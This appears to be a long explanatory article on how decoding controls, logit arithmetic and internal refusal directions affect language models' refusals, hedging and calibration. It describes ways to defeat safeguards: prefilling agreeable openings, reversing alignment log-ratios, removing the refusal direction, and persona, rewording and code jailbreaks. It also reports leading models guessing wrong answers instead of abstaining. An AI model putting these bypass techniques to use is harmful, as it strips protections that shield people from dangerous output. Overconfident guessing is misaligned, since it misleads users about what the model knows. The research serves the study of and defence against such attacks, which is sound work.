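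Anthropic does give a reason for a related restriction on editing conversations. Its interface encrypts a model's thinking before returning it, and programmers send it back with each new message so the model can continue from it. Since September 2026, Anthropic has checked, on newer models, whether the instructions, tools or messages before a piece of thinking have changed. The check applied at first only to new accounts, but it has covered every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 since their release in November. If something has changed, the request fails unless the programmer agrees to discard the thinking.

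Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the check is meant to prevent distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output without permission. A user could edit the earlier conversation to get Claude to print the reasoning that the encryption was meant to hide. Anthropic argues that models trained this way may gain Claude's capabilities without its safeguards, so the commercial and safety motives overlap. The company also mentions lower costs and faster responses, because unchanged conversations let it reuse earlier computation. It doesn't present the check as a defence against jailbreaks.

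### Effects on users and researchers

Withdrawing a control stops people from using it to skip refusals, but it also stops outside researchers from using it to test models. Prefilling, for example, is a simple way to find out whether a model's safety training affects more than the opening words of its answers. Anthropic used it for a similar purpose when it assessed Opus 4, letting an automated auditor write the start of the model's answers, and sometimes of its thinking, to see how the model would continue. Researchers who have only the public interface can no longer run such tests on the newest Claude models.

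Restrictions can also mislead people who do not notice them. Anthropic's interface returns an error when a program asks Opus 4.7 for a different temperature. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the setting. A researcher who used OpenRouter to compare the model's refusals at several temperatures would receive answers from the same distribution each time. The results would seem to show that temperature has no effect on the model's safety, even though the temperature never changed.

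Like Anthropic, Moonshot AI and OpenAI limit these controls. The limits differ between models and can change with each release, so a finding about what a programmer can do with a hosted model needs a date and the exact model name.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw these controls once people have downloaded the model. Anyone with a copy of Llama 2 7B Chat can still write the opening words of its response, ban any token or insert a passage in the middle of a refusal. The developer can only make the model more robust before releasing it, for example through recovery training, and users can still fine-tune their copies on harmful examples.

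## Adding and subtracting alignment with a second model

Bans, boosts and forced openings require a person to choose which words to change. Another kind of decoding control, called logit arithmetic, takes the changes from a second model. The log-ratio of an aligned model's token probabilities to its base model's measures how much training raised or lowered the probability of each token. Software can add this log-ratio to a different model's logits, or add a larger or smaller multiple of it to the original base model's logits, without further training.

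### The formula

At each step, three models read the same text, and the software combines their logits for every token v:

z′(v) = t(v) + λ · [a(v) − b(v)]

Here t(v) is the target model's logit, which the method changes. The aligned model gives the logit a(v), and its base model gives b(v). The scaling factor λ sets how much of the difference between these two to add. Decoding then continues as usual from the new logits.

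The bracketed term equals the log-ratio plus a constant that is the same for every token, so softmax cancels the constant. The formula therefore multiplies the target's probability for each token by (aligned probability / base probability)^λ, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The log-ratio gives every token its own adjustment at each position, unlike a ban or boost on a single token.

Suppose the target is the base model from the worked example, which refuses 5% of the time. Training multiplied its odds of refusing by e¹⁰, so a scaling factor of λ multiplies them by e^(10λ).

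| Scaling factor | Odds of refusing | Probability of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.053 to 1 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 1.06 to 1 | 51.4% |
| 0.5 | 7.8 to 1 | 88.7% |
| 1 | 1,159 to 1 | 99.91% |

Less than a third of the trained shift is enough to make a refusal more likely than not. Reducing the scaling factor shrinks only the differences that training introduced, so the text can stay coherent while refusals become rarer. Raising the temperature instead shrinks every gap between logits, including those that separate sensible words from nonsense.

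### Changing the strength of a model's own alignment

The simplest use of the formula combines a model with its own reference version. Testing each value of β, the penalty strength in preference training, normally takes another training run. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed that combining the two models with a scaling factor of λ approximates a model trained with a penalty of β/λ. A factor of 2, for example, approximates training with half the penalty.

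This is exact for the probabilities of whole answers but only approximate when the software works token by token. With a factor between 0 and 1, the exact formula makes an opening less likely if the two models disagree about what follows it. The token-by-token version doesn't account for those later disagreements because it can't look ahead.

To see how much this matters, Liu, Guo and colleagues compared the method with models they had retrained. In a simple test that rewarded summaries of 40 to 50 tokens, the two approaches produced summaries with similar rewards and lengths. In a more realistic summarising task, with factors from 0.5 to 10, a judge model's preferences were also very similar for both approaches. A second measure checked whether a model gave the better of two summaries a higher average log-probability. On this measure, the gap between the two approaches widened as the factor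 rose.

One example of the effect on refusals is a question to the open model Zephyr 7B about making a fake credit card. At a factor of 0, the answer contained steps. At 1/6, it included a condemnation of crime but still followed it with a general overview, and at 1 it contained strong advice against the idea. At 10, the answer still included a warning, but its words began to run together.

Running two models of the same size doubles the time and memory needed for decoding. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids this by training a single model to match the combined distribution, which puts the adjustment back into the weights.

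### Borrowing alignment from smaller models

The target can also be much larger than the two models that supply the log-ratio. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called proxy tuning, which took the difference between the logits of the chat and base versions of Llama 2 7B and added it, with a factor of 1, to the logits of the 70-billion-parameter base model.

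| Model | Preferred to a reference answer | Maths accuracy | Toxic continuations | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat | 82.5% | 23.0% | 0.0% | 81.3% |
| 70B base | 3.7% | 9.6% | 67.4% | 53.9% |
| 70B base with proxy tuning | 88.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% | 85.1% |
| 70B chat | 90.4% | 51.8% | 0.0% | 79.6% |

Proxy tuning closed 88% of the gap between the 70B base and chat models, averaged over Liu, Han and colleagues' five measures, but the results varied widely by task. It removed all of the toxic continuations but closed only about half of the gap in maths. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' adjusted final layer recovered safety more fully than reasoning. The toxicity test measured whether models would continue lists of hateful statements, so it is weak evidence of how they would respond to requests for dangerous instructions.

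Liu, Han and colleagues varied the scaling factor from 0.2 to 2 on a set of misleading questions. Answers became steadily more truthful as the factor rose, but they were most informative at 0.4, possibly because a larger factor made the model decline to answer more often.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, had used the same formula to separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning. Using a larger base model mainly made answers more accurate, while taking the log-ratio from larger models mainly made them more helpful. Combining a large base model with the log-ratio from a small pair of models produced nearly 70% of the accuracy gain of a large fine-tuned model over a small one.

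Each token requires one run of the large model and two of the small ones, so the method adds little computation when the small models are much smaller than the large one. Mitchell and colleagues made generation up to about 2.5 times faster by using speculative decoding, with the small tuned model as the draft model.

### Contrasting safe and unsafe versions of one model

A developer without a suitable pair of models can get a similar contrast by giving one model two different prompts. In *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tuned one prompt to encourage refusals of harmful requests and another to encourage compliance with any request. The prompts are lists of numbers, not readable text, that go directly into the network, and tuning them took less than three minutes per model. At each step, the software halves the logits produced with the unsafe prompt and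 subtracts them from the logits produced with the safe prompt.

Zhao and colleagues always picked the token with the highest combined logit. Subtracting half of the unsafe logits therefore picks the same token as adding the full difference between the safe and unsafe logits to the safe ones, which is the earlier formula with a factor of 1. Subtracting a larger share raises the factor quickly, to 4 at a share of 0.8. This helps explain why they found that too large a share made answers less safe and suppressed sensible words.

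The share of harmless answers rose from 71.4% with an ordinary safety prompt to 92.4%, averaged over seven models and five sets of harmful requests. Simpler versions without tuned prompts already reached about 85%, so most of the gain came from the contrast itself. Models with little safety training improved most. Zhao and colleagues also compared three models with an older OpenAI model on general instructions. Their win rate fell by 2 percentage points on average, and by 7 points for one of them. The model has to process two inputs for each answer.

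*SAFEINFER* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) instead subtracted the output of a copy of the target model fine-tuned to give harmful answers, and also shifted the target's internal state towards safer responses. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the two steps together reduced harmful answers on one test from 20% to 2.7%, while accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell only from 46.9% to 46.5%. The subtraction alone reduced harmful answers to 1.9%, and the internal shift alone to 14.6%, so the subtraction accounted for most of the reduction. The method was less effective on a Mistral model, where harmful answers fell from 65% to 21.5%.

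### A small helper trained for safety

These methods mostly add ordinary refusals, which a forced opening can skip. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) tried to transfer the ability to abandon a harmful answer partway through. They gave Qi and colleagues' recovery training to the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama and used it as a helper for larger models that had not received that training.

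Simply mixing in the helper's probabilities did not work well, because a small share left the large model vulnerable and a large share made it worse at maths. Wang, Zhu and Cheng therefore made the mixture depend on how often the two models agreed. The software measures agreement by tracking how many of the helper's draft tokens pass a check against the combined distribution. While agreement is high, the helper has a weight of 30% and the software mostly considers tokens that both models rank highly. When agreement falls, which happens more often with harmful requests, the helper's weight rises to 80% and the software considers the top tokens of either model.

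With 20 tokens of a harmful answer already in place, the helper method reduced Llama 2 7B Chat's rate of harmful output from 34.2% to 5.8%. Direct recovery training of the large model lowered the rate to 4.5%. But the model mistakenly refused 29.6% of harmless but sensitive requests after direct training, compared with 20.8% with the helper method and 20.0% with neither.

Unlike the other methods, this one saved time, because it builds on speculative decoding. Generating a token took 89% of the usual time for the 7B model and 71% for a 13B version. But the helper's weakness at maths lowered the 13B model's maths score from 32.3% to 26.5%.

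### Models with different vocabularies

Adding logits requires the models to share a vocabulary. If token 500 is "cannot" in one model and "river" in another, their logits for it are unrelated. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids this requirement by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte, a smaller unit that all the models share. With this method, a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models improved the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which then outperformed the small tuned model.

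Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) designed another method, AlignBeam, for specialised models that stopped refusing harmful requests after further training. At each step, it takes the 50 most likely tokens from a small aligned model, converts them to text, and looks up the matching tokens in the specialised model's vocabulary. It then averages the two models' probabilities. When the models come from different families, about 12% of the tokens have no single match, and the standard version drops them. AlignBeam usually mixes only the first six tokens of an answer. The specialised model then finishes three candidate answers on its own, and a small judge model picks the safest.

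Chawla and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each with the aligned Qwen2.5 3B as the helper. On one set of harmful requests, the average refusal rate, measured by stock phrases, rose from 38.1% to 91.5%. The share of responses that a judge model rated harmless rose from 66.5% to 97.2%. The second gain is smaller because base models often respond with harmless gibberish.

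Generation took about five times as long with three candidates and twice as long with one. Accuracy on maths and medical questions fell by only 0.4 percentage points, but the helper also passed on its mistaken refusals. On a test of harmless requests that look harmful, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 22.3%, up from 11.0%.

Not all of AlignBeam's effect comes from borrowed alignment. With an unaligned helper of the same size, Llama still refused 69.4% of the harmful requests, compared with 94.4% with the aligned helper and 17.5% with none. The unaligned helper may not have been a clean comparison, because another base model from the Qwen family refused 91.9% of these requests on its own. Starting every answer with a fixed refusal worked slightly better than AlignBeam, with 97.7% refused, and caused only a few more mistaken refusals. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that the first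 few words of an answer can make a base model much safer.

### Evidence that refusals are in the distribution

Proxy tuning gives the clearest evidence so far that trained behaviour appears in a model's next-token distribution. The 70B base model's weights never changed, and at each step the smaller models contributed only one number for each token in the vocabulary. Toxic continuations still fell from 67.4% to zero. Those numbers would not have transferred safe behaviour if the smaller models' training had put it in a rule or filter outside the probabilities.

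The behaviour's transfer to a different model matters because adding a model's log-ratio back to its own base would be weak evidence on its own. That addition reproduces the aligned model by definition, whatever the training did.

The transfer changes the 70B target model's output without changing its weights, so the model goes back to its old behaviour as soon as the software stops adding the log-ratio. Chawla and colleagues conclude that "safety alignment is not an intrinsic property of a model's weights" because it can be transferred from one model to another. Their result shows that the target can refuse requests without storing the refusals in its own weights, but those refusals still depend on the helper's weights.

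Someone with suitable models can also reverse the sign of the log-ratio to cancel the shift that training produced. This gains little if one of those models is the aligned model's own base version, because cancelling the whole shift reproduces the base model's distribution with about twice the computation. The log-ratio also includes everything else that training changed, so cancelling it removes instruction-following along with the refusals. The 70B base model's answers were preferred to the reference answers in only 3.7% of comparisons.

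### Limits of logit arithmetic

The formula needs a logit for every token at every step, which hosted models rarely provide. Liu, Han and colleagues tried proxy tuning on GPT-3.5 when OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. It also could not continue a partly written answer, so they could adjust only a single token. On multiple-choice questions about recent news, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. Users of open-weight models have all the logits, but they can also fine-tune the weights directly.

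A small pair may also give the wrong log-ratio for a large model. Suppose the correct shift towards refusing is 10, as in the worked example, but the small pair gives 7. The combined model would then fail to refuse 1.7% of the time instead of 0.086%, or about 20 times as often. Errors can also make the combined model less useful. When Liu, Han and colleagues used a 7B model specialised in programming to steer the 13B base model, the combination solved 65.7% of the problems in one test, while the small model alone solved 68.9%.

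Small errors can add up over a long answer. If the log-ratio is off by 0.05 in the same direction at every token, the total error after 200 tokens is 10, as large as the entire trained shift in the worked example.

Mixing only the opening tokens avoids some of this extra computation and error, but the target model then writes the rest of the answer alone. When Chawla and colleagues mixed six tokens, one of their models, a maths specialist, began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer, so they extended the mixing to 20 tokens. On longer jailbreak prompts, AlignBeam raised the average refusal rate only from 19.5% to 21.0%. Adding it to the already aligned Llama 3.1 8B made that model less safe on the same prompts, with the share of responses that a judge model scored as correct falling from 62.2% to 52.0%.

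## Whether hedging can be removed in the same way

Preference training also teaches models to hedge, and a user who dislikes hedges could try to remove them with the same decoding controls. Skipping a refusal can bring out information that the model already has, but when a model answers "I don't know", it may not have the information, and skipping the phrase would then produce only a guess.

### Disclaimers, softened claims and abstentions

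"Hedging" can mean at least three things. One is the stock disclaimer, such as "This is not medical advice". Whether it appears depends on the subject of the question, not on whether the answer is right, so it is almost purely a matter of phrasing, and removing it doesn't make a correct answer wrong.

In a hedged claim such as "The bridge probably opened in 1931", the word "probably" helps a reader only if the model uses it more often in claims that turn out to be wrong. If the model writes it out of habit, the word, like a stock disclaimer, gives the reader no information about the model's accuracy.

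A model abstains when it declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge. Any model can write "I don't know", but to write it in the right places, a model needs an internal signal that separates the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. It also needs a threshold for how strong the signal must be before it answers. Training can move the threshold without improving the signal.

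### What graders reward

A model can learn to add disclaimers from a few examples. Lin and colleagues prompted base models with three sample answers that imitated commercial assistants by ending with summaries that included safety disclaimers.

Graders seem to like stated uncertainty much less. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues, without measuring it, that people often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one because the confident answer looks more complete. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference in five reward models, the networks that score answers during preference training. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some of the right and wrong answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning and maths.

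A sensible grader would rank an unhedged correct answer first, a hedged correct answer second, a hedged wrong answer third and an unhedged wrong answer last. All five reward models scored unhedged wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was the hedged one, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the penalty for hedging. They averaged a reward model's internal states for hedged answers and for plain ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. Before the model scored each answer, they removed the part of the internal state that lay along that direction, so the size of the correction varied from answer to answer. This reduced the penalty in all five models. The corrected models tended to score the plain wording higher on questions where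 they could already pick the right answer, and the hedged wording higher where they could not. The models evidently contained some information about their own accuracy, which the penalty had hidden.

Correcting for wording sometimes removes useful information too. In a second test, each answer ended with a label of low, medium or high confidence, and Fein and colleagues measured how well the label a reward model scored highest tracked its accuracy. The full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. They did not train any language models with these reward models, so the experiments show a pressure towards confident wording but not how much it affects assistants.

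Preference models may favor vagueness over open doubt. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) lists vagueness among these models' biases, with miscalibration rates above 50%. A language model trained on their scores could learn to avoid "I'm not sure" and still write generalities that are hard to prove wrong.

### Calibration before and after training

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Confidence can mean the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, or a statement in the text such as "I'm 70% sure". Researchers often measure calibration using token probabilities on multiple-choice tests. To get the expected calibration error, they sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each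 by the size of its group.

The best-known early result is that instruction training and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves, which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. Later measurements on open models agree. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) tested seven base models and their post-trained versions on a hard multiple-choice test, and calibration error rose in every pair. The table shows four of the pairs.

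| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so the error came from higher confidence. On a second test, which covered graduate-level science, the models' average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90%.

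The post-trained versions had been through every stage of training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of preference training. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) comes closer by training the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on the same data with different methods. It found that SFT gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. The DPO pairs can't have taught the model to express doubt, because the rejected answer on open questions was an empty string, so the pairs favored any answer over none.

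The objectives themselves help explain the difference. Suppose that a model's best guess on a certain type of yes/no question is right 75% of the time, and that the model cannot tell which guesses are wrong. SFT on the correct answers minimises

−0.75 · log p − 0.25 · log(1 − p)

where p is the probability of the best guess. This is lowest when p is 0.75, so SFT rewards honest confidence. Reinforcement learning that pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives the best guess an average reward of 0.75 and the other option 0.25. With β at 0.1, the earlier formula multiplies the odds of the best guess by e⁵, or about 148. If they start at 3 to 1, they end at about 445 to 1, and the model gives its guess a probability of 99.8%. It is still right only 75% of the time.

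Post-training can disturb calibration in other ways. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* cites work in which instruction-trained models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own output than when the user supplied it. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the answers of Llama 2's chat version depended more on how a question was worded than those of the base version.

Hu and colleagues recovered much of the lost calibration by blending the weights of the base and post-trained models. For Llama 3.1 8B, a blend 70% of the way from base to post-trained cut the calibration error on the science test from 0.320 to 0.065 and raised accuracy from 29.1% to 33.0%. Logit arithmetic with a factor below 1 is the nearest equivalent in decoding, but the experiment changed the weights, so it does not show that mixing logits would work as well.

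### What decoding can change

Disclaimers should be the easiest hedges to suppress, but banning their words can lead the model to paraphrase them. Suppose a model has just finished an answer about a medicine. It has a 60% chance of continuing with "Remember", 15% with "However" and 10% with "Please", each of which starts a disclaimer, and a 15% chance of stopping. Banning "Remember" multiplies the other probabilities by 2.5, so the chance of a disclaimer falls from 85% to 62.5%.

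A longer list of banned words would block more disclaimers but also damage ordinary text, since "However" often introduces a real exception. Deleting the last sentence after the text is generated may work better, because the answer comes before it. This doesn't help with a refusal, which usually contains no answer.

There is little evidence on this point. The example shows what is mathematically possible, not how often real models paraphrase a banned disclaimer. The measurements of refusals under changed decoding do not apply to hedges.

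Banning "probably" is riskier. Instead of "The bridge probably opened in 1931", the model may write "The bridge opened in 1931", a stronger claim on the same evidence. If the model used "probably" more often when it was wrong, readers lose a useful warning.

A user can also stop a model from abstaining, for example by prefilling "The answer is". The model must then give some answer. If its threshold for answering was too strict, that answer may well be right, but if it had no relevant knowledge, the answer will be made up.

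Temperature can correct one kind of miscalibration. A developer can ask the model questions with known answers, find the temperature at which its token probabilities best match its accuracy, and use that temperature whenever the software reads a confidence from those probabilities. For example, two hypothetical models each answer 50 familiar and 50 obscure yes/no questions, and both get 88% of the familiar ones and 62% of the obscure ones right. The gap between model A's two logits is 8 on familiar questions and 2 on obscure ones, while model B's gap is 4.4 on all of them.

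| | Familiar questions | Obscure questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of both models | 88% | 62% |
| A's confidence at temperature 1 | 99.97% | 88% |
| A's confidence at temperature 4 | 88% | 62% |
| B's confidence at temperature 1 | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| B's confidence at temperature 4 | 75% | 75% |

A temperature of 4 makes A's confidence right for both groups. B's confidence is right only on average, because its logits do not distinguish familiar questions from obscure ones and no temperature can add that distinction. Software that showed only answers with at least 80% confidence would now show A's familiar answers and hide its obscure ones, but it would hide all of B's answers. The calibration error would not reveal this difference, because B's answers all have 75% confidence and 75% of them are correct.

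Both models still answer 25 of the 100 questions wrongly, because dividing the logits by 4 does not change which option ranks first. Hu and colleagues also note that temperature scaling adjusts confidence but cannot improve accuracy. Sampling answers at that temperature would lower B's accuracy from 75% to 62.5%, because B would pick its top-ranked option only 75% of the time.

The repair applies to probabilities that software reads, not to the model's wording. A model that writes "I'm certain" too often gives "certain" a high probability in that position. A higher temperature would make the word rarer after both right and wrong answers. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) treats a fixed correction of this kind as too limited and adjusts the model and the calibration settings together.

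### Where hedges appear

Refusals depend heavily on the first few words of a response, but many hedges come later. Lin and colleagues found that the token that starts "Remember" always led to a closing sentence reminding the user of important points. Other shifted words, such as "However", can come anywhere in an answer, and the model can soften a claim wherever it states a fact. Controlling the opening of a response is therefore a poor way to remove its hedges.

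Chen and colleagues give indirect evidence that accuracy also depends on more than the opening of a response. Their adjusted final layer made a base model's next-token distributions very close to the aligned model's for roughly the first ten tokens, but less close after that. It also recovered safety more fully than truthfulness. The truthfulness test does not count hedges, and a model can fail it by being wrong or by saying nothing useful, so the result shows only that truthfulness was harder to imitate than refusal.

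It is less clear whether a user can steer hedging without also changing refusals. When Fein and colleagues removed the hedging direction from their reward models, accuracy on a broad test that includes safety stayed at 70.1%. So hedging can be largely separate from what the test measures in a model that grades answers, but the same may not be true of a model that writes them. As Hu and colleagues blended their models' weights back towards the base version to restore calibration, toxic output increased. Logit arithmetic has the same drawback, because its scaling factor applies to everything that training changed.

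### How often leading models guess

Whether a model abstains depends partly on what its developer rewards. If a test gives no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* says that most benchmarks reward guessing.

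Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, built its AA-Omniscience test to penalise guesses. At its launch, the test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

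The rate ignores right answers, so it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give a fully correct answer.

Rates varied widely among leading models in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

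A high rate does not mean that most of a model's answers are wrong. The firm's net score appears to be the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so readers can estimate the missing figures in the table.

| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | 79% | 12% | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | about 65% | about 17% | 50% |
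| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | about 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | about 2% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 guessed at a higher rate than Opus 5.5 but gave fewer wrong answers, because it answered more questions correctly and had fewer left to guess on. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Fable 5.2, which puts Astra's share of wrong answers between 12% and 21%. The two Gemini models answered fewer questions correctly than the Claude models but abstained far more often.

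These figures do not show why some models guess more often than others. The models differ in their training data, preference training, knowledge and effort settings, and any of these could affect how often they guess. The figures also do not show what decoding could change, because Artificial Analysis did not vary temperature or ban words.

They suggest that a model's willingness to abstain can change a lot while its knowledge changes little. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest rise in accuracy. LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests fewer than two billion parameters, had one of the lowest rates, at 8%. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, so a setting customers choose may affect how often a model guesses even when its weights stay the same.

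## Refusal inside the network and in written reasoning

Proxy tuning transferred safe behaviour from one model to another using only next-token probabilities. A network computes those probabilities in dozens of layers, so researchers who have the weights can also study refusals inside the network, by measuring and altering what happens in those layers.

### Activations and directions

A network represents each token of the text as a list of numbers, typically several thousand. Each layer reads the lists for that token and the tokens before it, then adds something to the current list. Researchers call these numbers activations. After the last layer, the final list, h, and the list wᵥ that the network stores for token v give that token's logit:

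zᵥ = wᵥ · h

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results.

A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers, the same length as h, that activations can match more or less closely. Like the hedging direction that Fein and colleagues removed, it is usually the difference between the average activations for texts that have a property and for texts that don't. Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The direction would be (4, 0), so only the first number would help to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

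Adding a direction r to the final activations changes each token's logit by wᵥ · r, ignoring a rescaling step in many networks. This is equivalent to a fixed list of boosts and penalties, which a user could also apply through decoding. A direction added in an earlier layer passes through the later layers, which respond differently to each text, so a fixed list generally can't reproduce its effect.

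### One refusal direction or several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that chat models' refusals depend heavily on one direction in their activations. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. They gave unsafe answers when the researchers removed the direction, and refused harmless requests when the researchers added it. Removing or adding the direction requires access to the network's internal computation, so it is not a decoding change, although it can leave the weights unchanged.

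Later work found that different kinds of refusal have different directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues calculated a direction for each of 11 kinds, including refusals over crime, hate speech, vague questions and tasks the model could not do. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, typical pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to 0.

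Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, for both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details. Removing the safety direction almost eliminated refusals of harmful requests, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a core of internal features and that more specialised features shape their style. *Minionese* (2026) cites other work that found families of directions that can control refusal.

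### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token before the answer, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. Activations at the request's last token grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the later token grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

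Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed another test to distinguish them. After each request, they asked the model whether it could cause harm and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A reader of their online summary objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making the tokens that models use in refusals more likely.

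In *HARC* (2026), Chua, Wu and colleagues used both directions to compare three kinds of jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B. Jailbreaks that gave the model a persona lowered only the refusal signal, reworded requests lowered only the harm signal, and requests disguised as code lowered both. The model answered the reworded requests even though its refusal signal was active, which suggests that refusal is not a simple switch.

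The harm signal often returned once the model began to answer. Over the first 32 tokens of the answer, the activations for successful persona and rewording jailbreaks resembled those for ordinary harmful answers, while the code jailbreaks gave a weaker signal. Chua and colleagues then fine-tuned models so that the harm and refusal signals rose together in both the prompt and the answer. This reduced the average attack success rate by a factor of about 4.7 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

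Training can also make refusals less dependent on a single direction. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), Xie, Zhang and colleagues trained models to refuse while randomly removing the refusal direction from some layers and tokens, so the models had to learn to rebuild the refusal from what was left. Across four model families and six kinds of attack, attack success fell by about 95%.

### What happens inside during a forced opening

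*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, July 2026) studies how forcing the opening words of a model's answer defeats refusals. The main model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, normally refused all 100 harmful requests, but it refused only 3% when its answer began with a few words of agreement.

Kwon trained a classifier to score the harmfulness of a request from the activations at the last token of the prompt. Requests the model answered after a forced opening averaged 0.975, compared with 0.966 for refused requests and 0.055 for harmless ones. The forced opening could not have lowered these scores, because it comes after the prompt and the network processes each token using only the text before it. The scores show that the harm signal was strong by the end of the prompt, even for requests the model went on to answer.

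To find out where the refusal failed, Kwon added the harm direction to the activations at different positions in the answer, covering the forced words and the next 18 tokens.

| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| First token only | 9% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Throughout | 41% |

The first half was enough, but the first token alone was not. Part of the effect came from simply disturbing the model. In a closely related test, adding the harm direction restored refusals for 48% of requests, while random directions of the same strength restored them for 14% on average. Adding the harm direction only to the tokens that the model generated restored at most 3% of refusals, so it had to be added to the forced words too.

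Kwon had more success with the average difference between the model's activations when it refused and when it complied. Adding this difference to the activations during the first half of each answer to new requests restored 74% of refusals, while adding a random change of the same size restored none.

These experiments show where a refusal can be restored, but not whether the forced opening suppresses refusal or merely gives the model a text to continue. To investigate this, Kwon blocked some of the network's attention, which lets the computation for one token draw on earlier tokens. The refusal rate rose from 3% to 24% when the early part of the answer was blocked from drawing on the forced words, but was about 1% when an equal amount of attention to other words was blocked.

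The same block reduced harmful content from 64% to 25% in the base version of the model, which had no safety training for the opening to suppress. Most of the forced opening's influence therefore seems to come from the model's general tendency to continue a text as it began. Lyu and colleagues explain the weakness the same way.

When the forced words were blocked, the aligned model moved about eight times as much probability to refusal words as the base model did. The forced opening may have been suppressing a refusal mechanism, or safety training may have made refusal the model's fallback when it has no other text to continue. Kwon's data cannot fully separate these explanations.

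The study included no frontier models, and the full set of experiments covered only two models, with 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. Forced openings also prevented most refusals in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, but blocking attention did not clearly restore refusals in the aligned 7-billion-parameter model.

### Where decoding enters the computation

Each step of generation has three parts:

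hₜ = F(x₁ … xₜ; weights)

pₜ = softmax(W · hₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = a token that decoding picks from pₜ

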